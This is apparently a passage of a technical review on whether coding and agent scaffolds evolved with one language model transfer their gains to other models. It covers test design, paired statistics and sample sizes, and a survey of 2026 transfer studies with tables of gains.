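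A model's *headroom* is the share of tasks it fails with the seed. A model that solves 90% of the tasks has 10 points of headroom, so no scaffold can raise its score by more than 10 points. A benchmark that suited the source model may therefore be too easy for a stronger target model.

The tester should hold back at least one target until the end, because a target whose scores influence the scaffold is part of the search. *cua-speedrun* (2026) reports an example from a different problem. A coding agent searched for ways to estimate a model's score on 107 computer tasks from only 32 of them, and it could check its methods on six models. Over 34 candidate methods, the error on those six fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the agent never saw, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00.

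### Running the seed with an equal budget

The evolved scaffold's score with a target model means little without the seed scaffold's score with the same model. Lin and colleagues' evolved scaffold scored 77.0% with its source model, GPT-5.4, and 61.8% with DeepSeek V4 Flash. The seed scored 51.7% with DeepSeek, so the evolved scaffold was still 10.1 points better there. The two scaffolds should also run in the same period, ideally alternating task by task, so that an unannounced change by the provider affects both.

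An evolved scaffold can outperform the initial one because it uses more compute. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) allowed several methods five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and averaged the results over three models. When no method could see the test results, the initial scaffold solved 68.2% of tasks in one attempt. It solved 72.3% when the model chose the best of five attempts, while the evolved scaffold solved 67.4%.

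A budget that includes the attempts made during the search is fair for comparing methods on one fixed set of tasks. But it penalizes a scaffold that will later work on thousands of other tasks, because the search runs only once. For a transfer test, the relevant budget is what each scaffold uses per task after the search.

The simplest solution is to test the seed in two ways, once as it is and once with enough repeated attempts to match the evolved scaffold's token use. If the evolved scaffold uses 2.4 million tokens per task with a given target model and the seed uses 0.8 million, the seed gets three attempts, and the target model picks one of the results without seeing the hidden tests. Comparing the evolved scaffold with the plain seed shows what users gain by switching, while comparing it with the repeated seed shows whether the edits help more than extra attempts alone would. The number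 of attempts has to be set separately for each target model, because models differ in how much they use a scaffold's extra features.

Time limits need particular care. Lin and colleagues fitted their step limit and timeout to GPT-5.4 at its "high" reasoning setting. The scaffold gained 7.3 points at that setting, but only 2.3 at the settings just below and above it. They point out that the highest setting pushed more runs past the timeout, and those runs count as failures. To avoid this, the tester can use practice tasks to find a limit that neither scaffold often reaches on the target model, apply it to both, and report how often each still ran out of time.

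A stated limit also has to be enforced. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that unenforced budgets inflated comparisons between automated machine-learning tools. *Evo-Bench* (2026) sets a good example with hard caps of 300 steps and one hour per attempt, although it ran each experiment only once.

### Using tasks the search never saw

A scaffold can contain knowledge about particular tasks, which may help any model that attempts them. *HarnessCompass* reports that moving its scaffold to Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced a gain of 8.0 points on the tasks used in the search and 3.4 points on the rest. Only the 3.4-point gain is a fair estimate of how much the scaffold helps the new model on new tasks. Judging by how the two sets combine into the total score, the search used only about a tenth of the tasks, so some of the gap between the two gains may be chance.

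Wang and colleagues divided Terminal-Bench into 45 tasks for the search, 10 for picking a scaffold and 34 for the final test. Zheng and colleagues used two final tests, one with 55 unseen tasks from the same sources as the training tasks and another with 80 from other subject areas.

If both the model and the type of task change, a smaller gain could come from either. The tester should therefore run the source model on the new tasks as well.

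### Rules to settle before the first run

The most important rule defines what will count as transfer. A workable one starts from the smallest gain that would justify using the scaffold, say 3 points. If the whole 95% interval for the gain on a target lies above zero, some gain transferred. If the whole interval lies below 3 points, no useful gain transferred at that threshold. Both can be true if a gain is real but too small to matter. If neither is true, the test is undecided. With four targets and a scaffold that has no effect, there is about a 10% chance that at least one interval lies above zero, so the plan should also include a correction for multiple tests.

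Hu and Tang (2026) followed such a plan in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. They wrote down their design and five hypotheses before the first run and listed every later deviation. Several of the hypotheses failed. A loss seen in their exploratory runs did not recur, and without the plan readers would probably never have learned that.

A transfer test also needs a rule for crashed runs. Wang and colleagues count them as failures, as do Lin and colleagues. *EvoX* (2026), which compares six scaffolds on six models, excludes invalid runs. Its main comparison uses only the 691 of 792 planned task-model pairs that have valid results for all six scaffolds. Dropping the other 13% could skew the comparison if one scaffold crashes more than another. A sensible compromise is to repeat a run if the provider or the test machine caused the crash, and to count it as a failure if the scaffold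 did. Whoever judges the cause should not know which scaffold produced the run.

The plan should also list the compatibility fixes it allows. A new model may require tool calls in another format, reject a temperature setting or accept less text. Translating the calls, removing the setting and adjusting the text limit are reasonable fixes, as long as both scaffolds get them. Rewording an instruction because the target model doesn't follow it is not a compatibility fix, because it resumes the search for a better scaffold, this time on the target model.

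Some cases are harder to classify. One of Zheng and colleagues' searches changed how the scaffold formats its messages to DeepSeek. If a change like that breaks on another model, the search caused the fault, and repairing it would hide a real failure to transfer. The tester should report the score without the repair as the main result, with the repaired score beside it.

### Comparing the scaffolds task by task

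Suppose the seed and the evolved scaffold each attempt the same 200 tasks once on a target:

| | Seed solved it | Seed failed |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved scaffold solved it | 85 | 25 |
| Evolved scaffold failed | 15 | 75 |

The seed solved 100 tasks and the evolved scaffold 110, a gain of 5 points. Only the 40 tasks on which they disagree, 20% of the total, say anything about which is better. If q is the share of tasks with a disagreement, g the gain and n the number of tasks, the standard error of the gain is

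√((q − g²)/n) = √((0.20 − 0.0025)/200) ≈ 0.031,

so the 95% interval is about ±6 points, from −1 to 11. Treating the two scores as separate samples, as the earlier intervals for the Darwin Gödel Machine had to, would give ±10. In 40 real comparisons between language models, *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the task-by-task method typically needed less than half as many test items.

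The usual significance test for such data is McNemar's test, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) recommends for comparing two systems on the same items. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two counts divided by their sum, here (25 − 15)²/40 = 2.5. This is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so these 200 tasks do not establish a gain.

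The two counts are also worth reporting separately. Xia and colleagues did this when they tested scaffolds from several search methods on new tasks with the same model. Their own method rescued 13.0% of all attempts and broke 9.7%. A rival method rescued 13.3% but broke 13.0%, for a net gain of only about 0.3 points. Even with 113 tasks and three runs of each scaffold, the interval for their own method's net gain of 3.2 points went from −2.4 to 8.8.

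Not every broken task is the scaffold's fault, though, because an agent can also disagree with itself.

### Repeating the runs

Bjarnason and colleagues measured a run-to-run standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. If the runs are independent, this implies that two runs of the same agent disagree on very roughly 5% to 30% of the tasks, so two identical copies of a scaffold could produce the 20% disagreement in the table above.

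Results still vary between runs at temperature zero, a setting that should in theory make a model's output repeatable. Two such runs of Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens (pieces of words), but one then searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the other searched a whole folder and solved the task. Temperature zero can also change what the test measures. DeepSWE-preview's score in the nano-agent scaffold fell from 31.4% at its recommended setting to 20.4% at temperature zero.

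The tester should keep the recommended temperature and run each scaffold several times on every model. Running the seed a few times on practice tasks before the main test will show how much a target model's scores vary between runs.

### How many tasks a test needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain g at the usual 5% significance level, a test with one run per scaffold needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − g²)/g²

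tasks. With 20% disagreement and a true gain of 5 points, that is 7.84 × 0.1975/0.0025 ≈ 620. With 200 tasks, the smallest gain that the test would reliably detect is about 9 points. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives 8.3 points for a similar case, with 200 questions and 17.5% disagreement, and warns that "no significant difference" establishes very little at that size.

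Showing that a scaffold helps one model 5 points more than another means measuring an interaction, which takes about twice as many tasks, roughly 1,240, and four times as many attempts, about 4,960. (If the same tasks benefit on both models, the test needs somewhat fewer.)

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so even the smaller test needs repeated runs. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) covers this case with a sample-size calculation for several answers per question. With K runs of each scaffold, the term q − g² becomes

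ω² + (v₁ + v₂)/K,

where v₁ and v₂ are the run-to-run variances of the two scaffolds, and ω² measures how much the true gain varies from task to task. Suppose each run-to-run variance is 0.06, close to the figure for Qwen Code in the study by Ben Sghaier and colleagues. That leaves 0.0775 for ω².

| Runs of each scaffold | Tasks needed | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 620 | 1,240 |
| 2 | 430 | 1,720 |
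| 3 | 370 | 2,220 |
| Unlimited | 240 | Unlimited |

It is better to spend money on new tasks than on repeated runs, as long as new tasks remain. On SWE-bench Verified, two runs of each scaffold would be enough if the search used fewer than about 70 of the tasks.

Terminal-Bench, with 89 tasks, is too small. Five runs of each scaffold could establish a 5-point gain on those 89 tasks, but even unlimited runs could not reliably detect a gain below about 8 points on similar tasks in general. Wang and colleagues used only 34 final tasks and two runs. Under the same assumptions, the smallest gain they could detect on one model is about 18 points, so the average gain of 0.0 they found on those tasks is weak evidence against a modest improvement.

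A claim about models in general also needs several targets. As Hardy and colleagues showed for leaderboards, more tasks can't average away differences in how models respond to a scaffold. If the true gain varies between models with a standard deviation τ, the standard error of the average gain over k targets is roughly

√((τ² + q/n)/k),

if the errors on different targets are independent. With τ at 4 points and q at 20%, two targets with 620 tasks each give a standard error of 3.1 points. Five targets with 248 tasks each use the same number of attempts and give 2.2. The price is that the gain on each single target becomes less certain.

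### Why the source score is too high

The top score in a long search is partly luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The winning scaffold will therefore usually gain less on a target model than it appeared to gain during the search, even if it has no special fit to its source model.

If a search produces 80 equally good scaffolds and tests each on 60 tasks, with a run-to-run variance of 0.06, chance gives each score a standard error of √(0.06/60), or 3.2 points. The highest of 80 such scores is on average 2.4 standard errors above the true value, so the winning score is nearly 8 points too high. If the winner appeared to gain 20 points over the seed, its real gain was about 12, and a 12-point gain on the target model means the full improvement transferred.

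Real scaffolds differ in quality, which usually makes the bias smaller. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, found the largest bias with small samples, noisy results and near-ties, and little bias when one option was clearly best. In *Winning by Peeking*, the bias was 0.27 points, compared with an upper bound of 1.30 from a simple formula. The bias was smaller mainly because all candidates faced the same test items, so luck they shared didn't affect which one won.

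In self-improvement the bias can still be large. Hu and Tang let small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and keep the versions that scored best. When the models used 16 questions to choose, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on questions the process had never used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Another experiment began with instructions that were already good. With 16 questions, the reported gains on two datasets were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on unused questions changed by −2.2 and 0.0 points. The models rewrote short instructions rather than whole scaffolds, so these figures may not apply to coding agents.

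The remedy is to rerun the seed and the winner on the source model with fresh tasks. Hu and Tang found that 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, at a tenth of the cost of the search, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. Reserving tasks for this rerun leaves fewer for the search. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks increases the selection bias by a factor of about 1.4. The fresh tasks keep that bias out of the reported gain, but the search is more likely to pick the wrong scaffold.

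### The percentage of the gain retained

The *retention ratio* summarizes a transfer test by dividing the gain on the target by the gain on the source. It is easy to understand, but it becomes unstable when the source gain is small. In the table below, the target gain is always half the source gain, and both gains have a standard error of 2 points, which corresponds to one run on about 500 tasks with 20% disagreement. The intervals come from Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a ratio.

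| Source gain | Target gain | Retained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 50% | 36% to 66% |
| 10 | 5 | 50% | 11% to 108% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 50% | −32% to 292% |
| 3 | 1.5 | 50% | No finite limits |

In the last row the true source gain could be zero, and then the ratio has no meaning at all.

Lin and colleagues measured a source gain of 7.3 points on 89 tasks, and gains of 2.3 to 10.1 points on other models and settings, which are 32% to 138% of the source gain. With only 89 tasks, the true source gain could easily be 4 or 12 points. The same results would be 58% to 253% of a 4-point gain, or 19% to 84% of a 12-point gain. The winner's curse also biases the ratio, because a source gain taken from the search itself is too large, which makes the share retained look too small.

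It is better to report both gains with their intervals, and the difference between them. The difference has a standard error of 2.8 points in every row of the table, whether the source gain is 30 points or 3.

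## What transfer tests since 2025 have found

Most transfer tests since those on the Darwin Gödel Machine have found that evolved scaffolds also help models that were not used in the search. The gains are usually a few percentage points, and most of the tests were too small to distinguish gains of that size from chance. In a few cases, the scaffolds lowered scores.

### The searches and the tests

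Four of the searches produced agents for coding or command-line work. Lin and colleagues started with a scaffold that had only a shell tool and ran ten rounds of edits on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 solved the tasks, analyzed the logs and wrote the edits. *HarnessCompass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used a similar procedure, also with GPT-5.4, but banned edits that mention a particular task, test or code library. The search used only 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which left 450 for the final tests.

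*SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) used no benchmark tasks during the search. Its agent reads records of earlier editing sessions, looks for tools that failed or were missing, and rewrites its own code accordingly. One search with OpenAI models and one with DeepSeek models each produced two scaffolds. *MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added a store of notes on past attempts, which the agent uses to adjust its scaffold to each new task. The other models in the transfer test therefore received a fixed memory along with the scaffold.

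Two searches covered other kinds of tasks. *AutoSaddler* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved a general assistant for GAIA2, a benchmark of simulated smartphones, each filled with an invented person's data. The search used two of these phones and the tests used three others. *HarnessNet* (Qiu, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2026) evolved a team of four agents for ALFWorld, the household simulation described in the first section. Each agent has its own scaffold and editor, and feedback passes backward through the team.

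Finally, Zheng and colleagues evolved scaffolds on three models in SEAGym and tried each scaffold on the other models.

The table below gives the scores in percent and the gains in percentage points. The last column gives a rough 95% margin of error for each gain, assuming that each scaffold was run once and that the two scaffolds' results differ on 20% of the tasks, as in the previous section's example. Where a group averaged several runs, the true margin is somewhat smaller. The HarnessNet gains are too large for the 20% assumption, so their margins are calculated as if the two scores came from separate samples.

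| Study | Test tasks | Model | Seed | Evolved | Gain | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 89, used in the search | GPT-5.4 (source) | 69.7 | 77.0 | 7.3 | ±9 |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 | 10.1 | ±9 |
| | | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 | 6.3 | ±9 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 | 5.1 | ±9 |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | 450, new | GPT-5.4 (source) | 51.6 | 60.4 | 8.8 | ±4 |
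| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2 | 73.6 | 3.4 | ±4 |
| Park and colleagues | 300, new | Claude Opus 4.6 (source) | 53.0 | 62.0 | 9.0 | ±5 |
| | | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 5.6 | ±5 |
| Yang and colleagues, GPT search | 120, new | GPT-5.6 Luna (same family) | 75.0 | 77.5 and 75.0 | 2.5 and 0 | ±8 |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 81.7 | 83.3 and 85.0 | 1.7 and 3.3 | ±8 |
| Yang and colleagues, DeepSeek search | 120, new | DeepSeek V4 Flash (same family) | 81.7 | 86.7 and 86.7 | 5.0 and 5.0 | ±8 |
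| | | GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.0 | 79.2 and 76.7 | 4.2 and 1.7 | ±8 |
| Huang and colleagues | 18, new | GPT-5.3-Codex (source) | 72.2 | 80.6 | 8.4 | ±20 |
| | | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0 | 58.3 | 5.3 | ±21 |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1 | 69.4 | 8.3 | ±20 |
| | | Qwen3.5-397B | 44.4 | 52.8 | 8.4 | ±20 |
| | | GLM-5 | 50.0 | 73.3 | 23.3 | ±18 |
| | | GPT-4.1 | 50.0 | 53.8 | 3.8 | ±21 |
| | | DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.3 | 44.4 | 11.1 | ±20 |
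| Qiu and colleagues | 109, new | Qwen3.5-9B (source) | 16.5 | 69.7 | 53.2 | ±11 |
| | | Gemma 4 | about 17 | 68.8 | about 52 | ±11 |
| | | Ornith 1.5 | about 17 | 49.5 | about 33 | ±12 |
| Zheng and colleagues, GPT-5.4 search | 55, new | GPT-5.4 (source) | — | — | 5.5 | ±12 |
| | | GLM | — | — | −7.3 | ±12 |
| Zheng and colleagues, DeepSeek search | 55, new | GLM | — | — | 7.3 | ±12 |
| | | GPT-5.4 | — | — | −3.6 | ±12 |

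The table has 20 results when the rows for the source model or its family are left out, and 18 of them are positive. Only five are larger than their margins: DeepSeek V4 Flash in the tests by Lin and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and the two HarnessNet targets. If no scaffold had any effect, about one result in 20 would fall outside its margin by chance, in either direction.

So at least some of the gains are probably real. But the 18 positive results out of 20 are weaker evidence than they would be if all 20 results were independent. They come from only 11 scaffolds, and a scaffold that happens to suit one set of test tasks will raise the scores of several models at once.

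### The same tasks or new ones

Lin and colleagues mention three target models in their abstract but five in their account of the experiment. The three are DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The other two are the lower and higher reasoning settings of GPT-5.4 mentioned in the previous section, so only three of the five tests use a different model.

All five results are positive, and Lin and colleagues conclude that the scaffold contains "general engineering experience rather than benchmark-specific tuning". However, the five tests used the same 89 tasks as the search, and the evolved scaffold includes a memory file with 12 lessons from those tasks, such as how to handle cancelled jobs that were waiting in a queue. When Lin and colleagues added only this memory to the seed, GPT-5.4's score rose from 69.7% to 75.3%, a larger gain than from any other single component.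 This memory may have helped the other models too.

Another of their experiments supports this suspicion. They ran the evolved scaffold on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, still with GPT-5.4, and it solved 75.6% of them. The seed solved 75.2%, so the gain was two tasks, though the evolved scaffold also used 12% fewer tokens. Lack of headroom can't be the main reason for such a small gain, because GPT-5.4 with the seed failed 25% of these tasks, close to the 30% it failed on Terminal-Bench. The result doesn't prove memorization, since SWE-bench tasks differ from command-line tasks in many ways, but the gains of 5 to 10 points on other models may hold only for the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks.

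The test by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues avoids this problem. On the 450 tasks not used in the search, their scaffold raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score by 3.4 points, or about 15 tasks. The rough interval is −1 to 8 points, so even a test of this size does not quite establish the gain. GPT-5.4 gained 8.8 points on the same tasks, which suggests that Claude got well under half of the benefit.

Claude had less room to improve, since it started at 70.2% and GPT-5.4 at 51.6%. But GPT-5.4 also gained more when measured in odds. The scaffold multiplied its odds of solving a task by 1.43 and Claude's by 1.18. The two gains differ by 5.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6, so the difference could be due to chance.

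Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also report results by software project and point to the astronomy library astropy, where Claude's score rose from 45.5% to 63.6%. The benchmark has only 22 astropy tasks, so this is a rise of four tasks.

### The clearest gains

The AutoSaddler test is probably the best evidence that a gain can carry over to new tasks and a new model at the same time. Park and colleagues used 300 tasks about three people who did not appear in the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 30.0% to 35.6%, with gains of 7.1, 6.0 and 2.9 points for the three people. They ran each scaffold three times, which reduces the margin of error from about 5 points to about 4.

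Haiku is a smaller model from the same company as the source model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the test doesn't show whether the scaffold would help a model from another company. Park and colleagues also report transfer results for only one AutoSaddler scaffold produced by a full search. They repeated the search, and the second scaffold gained 7.1 points with Opus on 112 of the tasks, compared with 9.2 for the first.

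They also moved scaffolds made with two earlier methods, GEPA and Meta-Harness, to Haiku. GEPA rewrites only the agent's prompts, while Meta-Harness can edit the whole scaffold. GEPA's scaffold gained 1.6 points on Opus and 1.4 on Haiku, and Meta-Harness's gained 0.2 on both. Both scaffolds brought little gain to Haiku, but they had gained little on Opus to begin with.

Park and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of AutoSaddler on both models, bringing the total to six scaffolds. Scaffolds with larger gains on Opus tended to have larger gains on Haiku (correlation 0.84). This correlation depends almost entirely on the full AutoSaddler scaffold, which was the best on both models, and a version without any checks for generalization, which was the worst on both, with losses of 2.4 and 3.1 points.

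The four scaffolds in between show no such relation. A version that skipped the detailed analysis of failures gained 4.8 points on Opus but lost 0.8 on Haiku, so a developer who saw only the Opus score would have considered it a success. A large gain on the source model may therefore be a good sign for other models, but a gain of a few points is weak evidence of how they will perform.

Qiu and colleagues report by far the largest transferred gains. When all four agents in their team ran on Qwen3.5-9B, the team solved 18 of 109 unseen ALFWorld tasks with its starting scaffolds and 76 with the evolved ones. With Google's Gemma 4, the team started at a similar level and solved 75 with the evolved scaffolds. With Ornith 1.5, a further-trained version of Qwen3.5-9B, it solved 54 with the evolved scaffolds.

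Gemma kept nearly all of the gain and Ornith about 60% of it, even though Ornith is the closer relative. Gemma's 8-bit weights may have helped it, since the other two models ran with 4-bit weights. Both gains are far too large to be due to chance.

Their relevance to coding agents is less clear. ALFWorld has a limited range of household tasks, so a rule that works in one game often works in another. Ding and colleagues found a scaffold that solved ALFWorld tasks without calling its model. The models in the HarnessNet tests were also small and could barely play the game without a scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B solved 13 of the 109 tasks that way.

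Qiu and colleagues chose the final scaffolds by their scores on 42 validation tasks, and they also ran the target models on those tasks. If the target models' scores influenced the choice, the transferred gains would be slightly too high, though this could hardly explain gains of 33 and 52 points.

### Gains of two to five tasks

Yang and colleagues found that scaffolds transferred in both directions between DeepSeek and OpenAI models. Scaffolds from the GPT search helped DeepSeek V4 Flash solve two and four more tasks out of 120, and those from the DeepSeek search helped GPT-5.6 Luna solve five and two more. The reported percentages all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, which suggests that each agent was run only once. Two runs of the same agent could easily differ by as much.

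Scaffolds showed no consistent advantage on models from the family used in their search, although a test of this size could miss a moderate one. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the scaffolds from the DeepSeek search solved 95 and 92 tasks, slightly more than the 93 and 90 solved by those from the GPT search. On DeepSeek V4 Flash, the scaffolds from the DeepSeek search also did better, solving 104 tasks each against 100 and 102.

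Transfer could also be easier for SelfSearch than for the other systems because larger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did all the editing, and smaller models only solved the tasks later. The edits never responded to a solver model's failures, so the scaffolds could not become fitted to a particular solver.

Yang and colleagues took their seed from the released code of the Darwin Gödel Machine, including its whole-file editor. All four lines of scaffolds added a way to replace exact passages within the first two generations, and the final agents used it on at least 96% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Repairing the seed may therefore again explain part of the gain. But the repair helps newer models much less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20% of its tasks with the original seed, while the models in the SelfSearch tests solved 75% and 82% with an adapted version.

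The MemoHarness results look stronger, with gains on all six target models, but Huang and colleagues tested on only 18 tasks, so each task is worth 5.6 points. The gains range from less than one task for GPT-4.1 to about four tasks for GLM-5.

Huang and colleagues report a mean gain of 0.098, or 9.8 points, for the models not used in the search, but that figure matches the average over all seven models, including the source model. The six target models alone average 10.0 points, so the slip makes little difference. Excluding GLM-5 has a larger effect, lowering the average to 7.4 points.

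The baseline is also unclear. Huang and colleagues describe a search that starts from a minimal scaffold, but the source model's baseline score of 72.2% is exactly the score they report for Codex, OpenAI's hand-built agent. They use Codex as the baseline elsewhere in the paper. If they did so here too, MemoHarness beat a much better scaffold than the minimal one, which would be more impressive. But the gains would then be differences between two products, and would not show how much the search improved on its starting scaffold.

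Extra computation is another possible reason for the gains. On the 18 tasks with GPT-5.3-Codex, MemoHarness processed 14.2 million input tokens and Codex processed 8.2 million. Most of the extra text was cached and billed at a lower rate, so MemoHarness cost less to run, but the model still had more information to work with. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they give no confidence intervals, and write that the gains suggest, but do not prove, that the changes are more than quirks of one model.

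### Scaffolds that lowered scores

Zheng and colleagues found both gains and losses when they moved evolved scaffolds to other models. With the scaffold evolved on DeepSeek, GLM solved four more of the 55 test tasks than with the seed scaffold, but GPT-5.4 solved two fewer. With the scaffold evolved on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 itself solved three more tasks than with the seed, while GLM solved four fewer.

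Each difference is only two to four tasks, well within the margin of 12 points, so these losses don't clearly show that the scaffolds suit some models and not others. If we dismiss the losses as noise, we should also dismiss most of the gains in the SelfSearch and MemoHarness tests.

Comparing the two evolved scaffolds directly on GLM is more informative. Their scores differ by eight tasks, or 14.5 points, with a rough interval from 3 to 26. That would normally count as a real difference, but it is the largest of several possible comparisons, so it may be partly due to luck. If the difference is real, GLM users would benefit from one scaffold and should avoid the other, and they could not have known which from the gains on the source models.

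VERSE covers ten scaffolds, nearly as many as the whole table above, so its average gain of nearly zero, mentioned in the first section, is a broader negative result. Some of those scaffolds could still have had real gains and others real losses.

Zhang, Dai and colleagues got a positive result when they moved DarwinX from a GPT model to a Claude model and tested it on a new benchmark. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to use the scaffold elsewhere, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the new model, because the tasks changed too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine was also tested with GPT-5, but without a seed score for comparison, so the transferred gain is unknown.

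### Whether weaker models gain more

In tests by Lin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the lowest seed score of the three target models, 36.5%, and gained the least. DeepSeek V4 Flash started 15 points higher and gained twice as much. These gains do not fit the team's suggestion that models with more room to improve depend more on a scaffold's help.

Huang and colleagues similarly explain GPT-4.1's small gain by saying that stronger models may leave less room for improvement. But GPT-4.1 and GLM-5 both had a baseline of 50.0%, and GPT-4.1 gained the least of the six models while GLM-5 gained the most. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest baseline and still gained 8.3 points.

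Comparisons with the source model don't settle how a model's strength relates to its gain either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both gained less than their respective source models, although Sonnet was stronger than its source model and Haiku was weaker. Each test included so few models that it could easily miss a modest relation between strength and gain, but the seed score alone is clearly a poor predictor of how much a scaffold will add.

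### Outside checks and unpublished results

In all six studies that reported only positive transfer results, the developers of a new method ran the transfer tests themselves. Outsiders have made two partial checks. In one, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues reran the search procedure of Lin and colleagues on SWE-bench Verified. After 20 rounds, GPT-5.4 gained 9.0 points on the 50 tasks used in the search and 3.1 on the other 450. This confirms that the procedure can raise scores, but much of the rise may be limited to the search tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test the resulting scaffold with another model.

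Park and colleagues also tested the GEPA and Meta-Harness scaffolds on Haiku and found gains of 1.4 points for GEPA and 0.2 for Meta-Harness. In both cases, though, the outside researchers had to adapt the older method to a different benchmark or setting. They were also developing a competing method, so they had less reason than the older method's inventors to get the best results from it.

Selective publication is a bigger concern, because a team whose scaffold fails on other models can simply leave the transfer test out of its paper. Even if scaffolds had no effect on new models, the published results would then show gains. If σ is the standard error of a test and only positive results appear, the average published gain is

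σ × √(2/π) ≈ 0.8σ.

This comes to about 3.3 points for a test with 120 tasks and about 8.4 for one with 18. The average transferred gains in SelfSearch and MemoHarness are 2.7 and 10.0 points, so such selection could produce similar figures. Nothing suggests that either group withheld results, but tests this small can't rule it out.

The same filter would produce smaller gains in larger tests. With 450 tasks, the average gain would be 1.7 points, half of what Zhang, Zhou and colleagues found. With 300 tasks, it would be about 2 points, well below the 5.6 that Park and colleagues found. The filter can't account for any of the HarnessNet gains.

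A rough overall figure is still possible for the tests on new tasks. Leaving out HarnessNet, whose gains are of another order, and weighting each study's average transferred gain by its number of tasks gives

(450 × 3.4 + 300 × 5.6 + 120 × 2.7 + 55 × (−1.2) + 18 × 10.0)/943 ≈ 3.9 points.

The margin is about 3 points, not counting differences between models and scaffolds, which the SEAGym results suggest could be large. The true average is probably lower than 3.9, because that figure leaves out the ten scaffolds from VERSE and selective publication would push it up.

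## Why a scaffold's gain carries over or disappears

The transferred gains in the previous section range from −7 points to more than 50. Several causes can shrink a gain, and some of them are not flaws in the scaffold. Each cause shows up differently in the logs of individual runs, so a tester can often identify it.

### Fewer failures left to fix

Suppose the seed scaffold solves a share p of the tasks with some model. The evolved scaffold rescues a share r of the tasks that the seed failed and breaks a share q of those that it solved. The failed tasks make up 1 − p of the total, so

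gain = (1 − p)r − pq.

Xia and colleagues derive this formula and point out that a high seed score reduces the gain in two ways. There are fewer failures to rescue and more successes to break. With r = 0.20 and q = 0.05, the result in percentage points is:

| Seed score | Rescued | Broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 70% | 6.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 4.5 | −2.5 |

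The gain falls to zero at a seed score of p = r/(r + q), which is 80% here, and becomes a loss above that. The scaffold in this example isn't overfitted to the source model, because its rates r and q are the same at every seed score.

In the HarnessCompass test, GPT-5.4 rose from 51.6% to 60.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose only from 70.2% to 73.6%. Headroom could explain the whole difference, because Claude had fewer failures to fix. If the scaffold broke 5% of GPT-5.4's successes, it must have fixed about 23.5% of GPT-5.4's failures. At those rates Claude should gain 3.5 points, and it gained 3.4. The match is this close only because of the assumed 5%, but the predicted gain stays between 1.6 and 5.4 points if the share of successes broken is anywhere from 10% down to zero. Claude's smaller gain is therefore no evidence that the scaffold suits GPT-5.4 better.

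Measured rates are available from the test in which Xia and colleagues compared four search methods on 113 new programming tasks. All four started from the same scaffold and model, which solved 73.2% of the attempts. They report rescued and broken attempts as shares of all attempts, which convert to these rates:

| Search method | Failures rescued (r) | Successes broken (q) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
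| TransHarness | 48% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Self-Harness | 49% | 18% | 0.3 |
| RRSI | 43% | 15% | 0.3 |
| Meta-Harness | 47% | 23% | −4.1 |

The best and worst scaffolds fixed nearly the same share of the model's failures, and differed mainly in the share of its successes they turned into failures. If both rates stayed the same, the Meta-Harness scaffold would add about 12 points to the score of a model that starts at 50%, so a developer who tested only on such a model would have no reason to suspect a problem.

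However, part of each rate is luck. The two runs of each Qwen Code release had different outcomes on about 12% of tasks, so rerunning an unchanged agent would seem to rescue 6% of all attempts and break another 6%. At a seed score of 73%, this variation alone gives r = 22% and q = 8%.

Comparing p, r and q between the source and target models shows whether the problem is headroom. If r and q are about the same on both and only p is higher on the target, the scaffold still works, and harder tasks should bring the gain back. A lower r or a higher q on the target has a cause other than headroom.

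### Models that cannot use the scaffold

A weak model has many failures that a better scaffold could fix, but it may be unable to use the scaffold. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, by Lin, Wu and colleagues, is the most detailed study of this problem. It varies the editor model and the solver model separately on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (500 requests that require tools on real servers) and SkillsBench (86 tasks from 11 fields).

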